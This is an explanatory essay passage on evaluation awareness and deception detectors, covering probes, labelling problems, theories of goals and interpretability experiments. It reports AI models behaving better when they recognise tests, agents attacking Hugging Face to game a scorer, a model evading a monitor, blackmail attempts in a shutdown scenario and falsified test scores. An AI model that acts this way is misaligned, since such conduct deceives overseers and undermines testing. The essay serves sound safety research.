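An agent may also change its behaviour because it realises it is being tested. Researchers call this realisation evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They measured it by how often the model's written reasoning referred to being tested, so part of the rise could reflect the model mentioning a suspicion it already had more often. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested than when they weren't.

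Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the testers will see it misbehave in about 7.9% of them. If it recognises 95%, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.5%. Repeating the same tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to 10%. To get closer, the testers would need to make the tests harder to recognise or study the model in ordinary use.

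Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew from the start that they were taking a test, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. They thought the scorer would judge whether they had captured a flag in the approved way, and that belief gave them no reason not to attack Hugging Face.

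## Deception detectors that read a model's internal states

A model can leave a motive out of everything it writes, but a motive that affects the model's behaviour must make some difference to its internal states. A deception detector is a program that looks for that difference, usually by reading the model's activations and estimating whether the model is trying to deceive someone. A reliable detector would let an observer find a dishonest motive without waiting for dishonest behaviour.

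### A probe with two numbers

The usual design is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model's activation had only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, instead of thousands. Engineers record it during three replies that they consider honest and three that they consider deceptive:

| Engineers' label | Activation (a₁, a₂) | Probe's score, 3a₁ − a₂ |
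|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Honest | (2, 3) | 3 |
| Honest | (3, 1) | 8 |
| Deceptive | (4, 1) | 11 |
| Deceptive | (5, 0) | 15 |
| Deceptive | (6, 2) | 16 |

The average honest activation is (2, 2) and the average deceptive one is (5, 1). The probe's weights are the difference between them, (3, −1). The two averages score 4 and 14, so the engineers put the threshold halfway, at 9. A new reply with the activation (4, 2) scores 10, and the probe flags it as deceptive.

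The engineers then test the probe on labelled replies that they didn't use to build it. An accuracy of 95% means that the probe agreed with their labels 95% of the time. Suppose every reply they labelled "deceptive" came from a character in a story, and every "honest" one from an ordinary conversation. A probe that responded to fiction would then get the same perfect score as one that responded to deception. To tell the two probes apart, the engineers would need replies from outside fiction that they were sure were deceptive.

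### Why the labels depend on beliefs and goals

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet has enough examples of this kind. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement could also be a mistake, so a person labelling it has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

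Animals can mislead others without wanting to. A stick insect's shape deceives birds. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player who bluffs has an idea of what the other players think, and would stop if the bluff were clearly failing. An experimenter could therefore test for such an idea in the dog by seeing whether it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it.

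Smith and colleagues find the same uncertainty in a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsh wording. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that nobody checks the summaries any more. If it had planned around the monitor, it might start to mention nationality openly, whereas a habit would probably continue unchanged.

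The backdoored models that probes have detected may also be acting from habit, so a probe that works on them might fail on a model that lies to achieve a goal.

### Test sets full of actors

Many existing tests have the model play a part. MASK, a test of honesty that xAI uses in its risk management framework, gives a model some facts and a reason to hide them. In one scene, the model guards classified documents under the White House, and after a possible breach the President asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described its ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, which suggests it was writing a character who lies rather than lying to the user.

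Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller model, judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the author of a MASK prompt was an AI researcher or engineer, but seldom did so for the real prompts. The questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't prove that the models regarded the scenarios as fiction when responding to them.

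Another common test has the model play a trading bot that can use an illegal tip and then hide having done so from its boss. The boss is a character, so the model may not think it is deceiving the person who wrote the scene.

The Harm Pressure dataset was designed to make models lie without giving them a character to play. In an early version, prompts combined a multiple-choice biology question with a claim that the correct answer would help the user build a weapon and an instruction to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter counted as deception if the model knew the answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. It may have wanted to refuse but felt bound by the single-letter instruction, or it may have wanted to deceive but been unable to hide it. The dataset has since been revised.

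Testers can also be wrong about what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to change its answer. When they told it only to *pretend* to be Qwen, it didn't stick to the claim like this. After a MASK scene, telling Gemini it could stop role-playing almost always made it give its real name. The system prompt may therefore have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. A tester who assumed Gemini still knew its own name would have labelled the statement a lie.

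These labelling errors are systematic, so they can favour a detector that responds to acting or to unusual prompts. Random errors would be less harmful because they would lower the scores of good and bad detectors alike.

### Other ways to get the labels

Testers could look for known falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing the opposite. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but testers still have to know what the model believes and decide whether a fictional character's lines count.

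When a model states in its written reasoning that it intends to mislead, testers can clearly label its answer as deceptive. But if they rely on written reasoning alone, they will label any unstated deception as honest. A detector that responded only to talk about deception would then score perfectly, while missing the deceptions that observers most need it to catch.

Another approach is to train a belief into the model, as researchers did in the auditing games. The training doesn't always work, especially if the belief is implausible, so the tester has to question the model to check. Questioning fails if the researchers have also trained the model to deny the belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a man or a woman. This belief changes a model's answers even when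 the model won't state it.

Agents give an observer better evidence than chat models do. When a person's actions contradict their words, we usually trust the actions. A chat model produces only words, so if it contradicts itself, an observer may not know which statement it believed. The Hugging Face investigators had evidence from actions, but real incidents have more possible explanations than designed tests.

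A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody can currently check it. A company would want such a check before delaying a release because of a detector's warning.

Even perfect labels would not be enough to train a detector if deceptive replies had nothing in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but each one comes out of a separate search, so the program may contain no representation of a discovered attack for a probe to detect.

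### What it takes to have a goal

Whether that chess program "likes" discovered attacks depends on one's theory of mental states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a belief or goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does, a method he calls the "intentional stance". On his view, the program likes discovered attacks if an opponent can predict its moves by supposing that it does.

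Realists about mental states also require a goal to be a state inside the agent that helps produce its behaviour. Some further require the agent to contain a structure that expresses what it believes or wants, like a sentence in a private language. If a thorough search found no such state, a realist would have a reason to deny that the program had the goal. A follower of Dennett could accept the result and still attribute the goal to the program.

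Smith and colleagues agree with Dennett, and accept that predictions may not determine a belief exactly. Suppose someone arrives at work without their keycard and says it is at home. The person may believe that it is in a coat pocket, on some flat surface, or just somewhere in the house. If all these beliefs predict the same behaviour, there may be no fact about which one the person has.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that researchers can't adopt Dennett's view and also claim to measure an objective property. They examine a measure that rates an agent by how well we can predict its actions if we assume it is pursuing a given goal. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so its search looks the same as aimless wandering. An experimenter can tell the two apart by putting cheese in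 the maze.

Other problems are harder to solve. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop another mouse from having it. Replacing the cheese with cream cheese would test one of these distinctions, but there would always be a finer one to test. Someone who only wants to protect a larder can ignore most of these distinctions. A second mouse also makes prediction harder. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

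Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise probes because two systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow might have only "yellow" in its head.

One study tested whether a probe can recover goals by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and giving their weights to a second program that had to identify each network's task. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against deception detectors, which usually read the activations of a single model. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so comparing raw weights across many networks is much harder.

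Their stronger argument draws on a study of mouse brains, which found cells that track a mouse's progress through a task, whatever the goal. An observer looking for a separate representation of each goal might miss such a mechanism.

### One robot, several readings

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a complete description of a machine and ask when someone can consistently treat it as an agent. POMDPs are decision problems in which an agent can't fully see its world. An interpretation assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states and adds an imagined world and a reward. The beliefs must change according to the laws of probability as inputs arrive, and each output must be the best action given the current belief. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the machine together with such an interpretation.

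Suppose a robot has one bit of memory. Every minute it hears a beep from the left or the right, stores the side, and moves to that side. We could say that it believes its charger is on that side and wants to be near it. We could also say that it believes a cat is on the opposite side and wants to avoid it. If the charger or the cat moves at random each minute and the beep always reveals where it is, both accounts meet the definition.

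In a third account, the beep is right only 80% of the time, so the robot is 80% sure where the charger is, but it should still move towards the beep. An engineer could not choose between the three accounts from a full circuit diagram alone.

The definition does rule out some accounts of the robot's memory. If the memory ignored the beeps, it could not hold beliefs about something the beeps reveal. An engineer could find out whether a charger or a cat's collar makes the noise, but Biehl and Virgo deliberately leave the robot's real surroundings out of the definition, because an agent can reason consistently and still be wrong about its world. An observer who wants to know what the robot's memory is about therefore has to decide whether to take its surroundings and history into account.

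### Changing a representation

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a state that merely accompanies a decision to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. A probe could read such a state accurately, as could a brain recording, so accuracy doesn't show that the state affects the decision. Showing that requires experiments that change the state and measure whether the decision changes.

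Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran many such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. To find states to change, for each word in a model's vocabulary they looked for a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They did this by calculating how a small change at one layer affects the last layer and averaging the result over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix, J, for each layer. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual method for scoring words gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say.

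They could then swap two words inside the model. Suppose an activation is (5, 1, 7), where the first number measures "spider", the second measures "ant", and the third holds everything else. Swapping the two words gives (1, 5, 7). In a real model the directions for two words can overlap, so the calculation is longer, but it still leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the ranked list partway through the network, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, the new answer became the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

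Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% in the median case. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it also contained some of the answer, "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same exchange can affect several tasks. After it replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the predicted answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It failed most often when the original word was only weakly present, so the method is far from a complete account of how the model stores such facts.

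### Readable but not used

Some of these experiments show why an accurate probe can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. The model's answers changed to French and Victor Hugo when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to do that. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all these tasks, so a probe for it would have worked about equally well in each, even though the swap changed the model's output in only some of them.

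The team also built probe-like directions for unspoken middle steps such as "spider" by averaging activations. They split each direction into a part made from up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the team also held the relevant word directions fixed. A probe could therefore rely mostly on activity that has little effect on what the model does next.

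### From a concept to a motive

Another experiment came closer than the spider example to changing a goal. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight", and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's internal state, the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, as it should if the model were choosing its words to reach a planned ending. If a goal is an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about, the planned rhyme was a small, short-lived goal, and this experiment found its internal cause.

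In the test most relevant to deception, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As the model read the emails, its ranked lists included "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, including "hypoth", "simulation" and "experiment". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scene was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%. So recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, because the model still refused in the other 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds. Removing such a broad set of words may have affected more than the model's suspicion of a test,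 so the 7% doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

The untouched runs also show that a word can appear in the list without a matching intention. The model never attempted blackmail in those runs, so a detector that treated "leverage" and "blackmail" as signs of a plan would have raised a false alarm. Someone reading about an affair may think of blackmail without considering committing it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's example of Opus 4.6 editing a file of test scores to make a system look better. The word "manipulation" appeared as the model typed the false figures, which could mean that it intended to manipulate someone or only that it recognised what it was doing. The false figures are better evidence of deceit than the word is.

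Finding no suspicious words doesn't show that a model is honest either. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might not use these word directions for well-practised misbehaviour, just as it could continue a Spanish passage without them. Their method also mainly detects single words from the model's vocabulary, so it can miss ideas that take several words to express.

These experiments give realists some of the internal causes they ask for. But the researchers could call a direction "spider" only because changing it had the effects they would predict if it represented a spider, so they were also relying on prediction, as Dennett recommends. Identifying the cause also leaves some questions open, such as whether the agent is maximising a reward or minimising its negative.

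The blackmail experiment also leaves open why recognising a test made the model behave better. The model may have been trying to impress its testers, or it may have treated the scene as an ethics question and answered sincerely. Removing the recognition would weaken either motive, so it can't separate them. An experimenter could instead leave the recognition in place and convince the model that nobody would ever see its answer. The model should then behave worse only if it had been trying to impress its testers.
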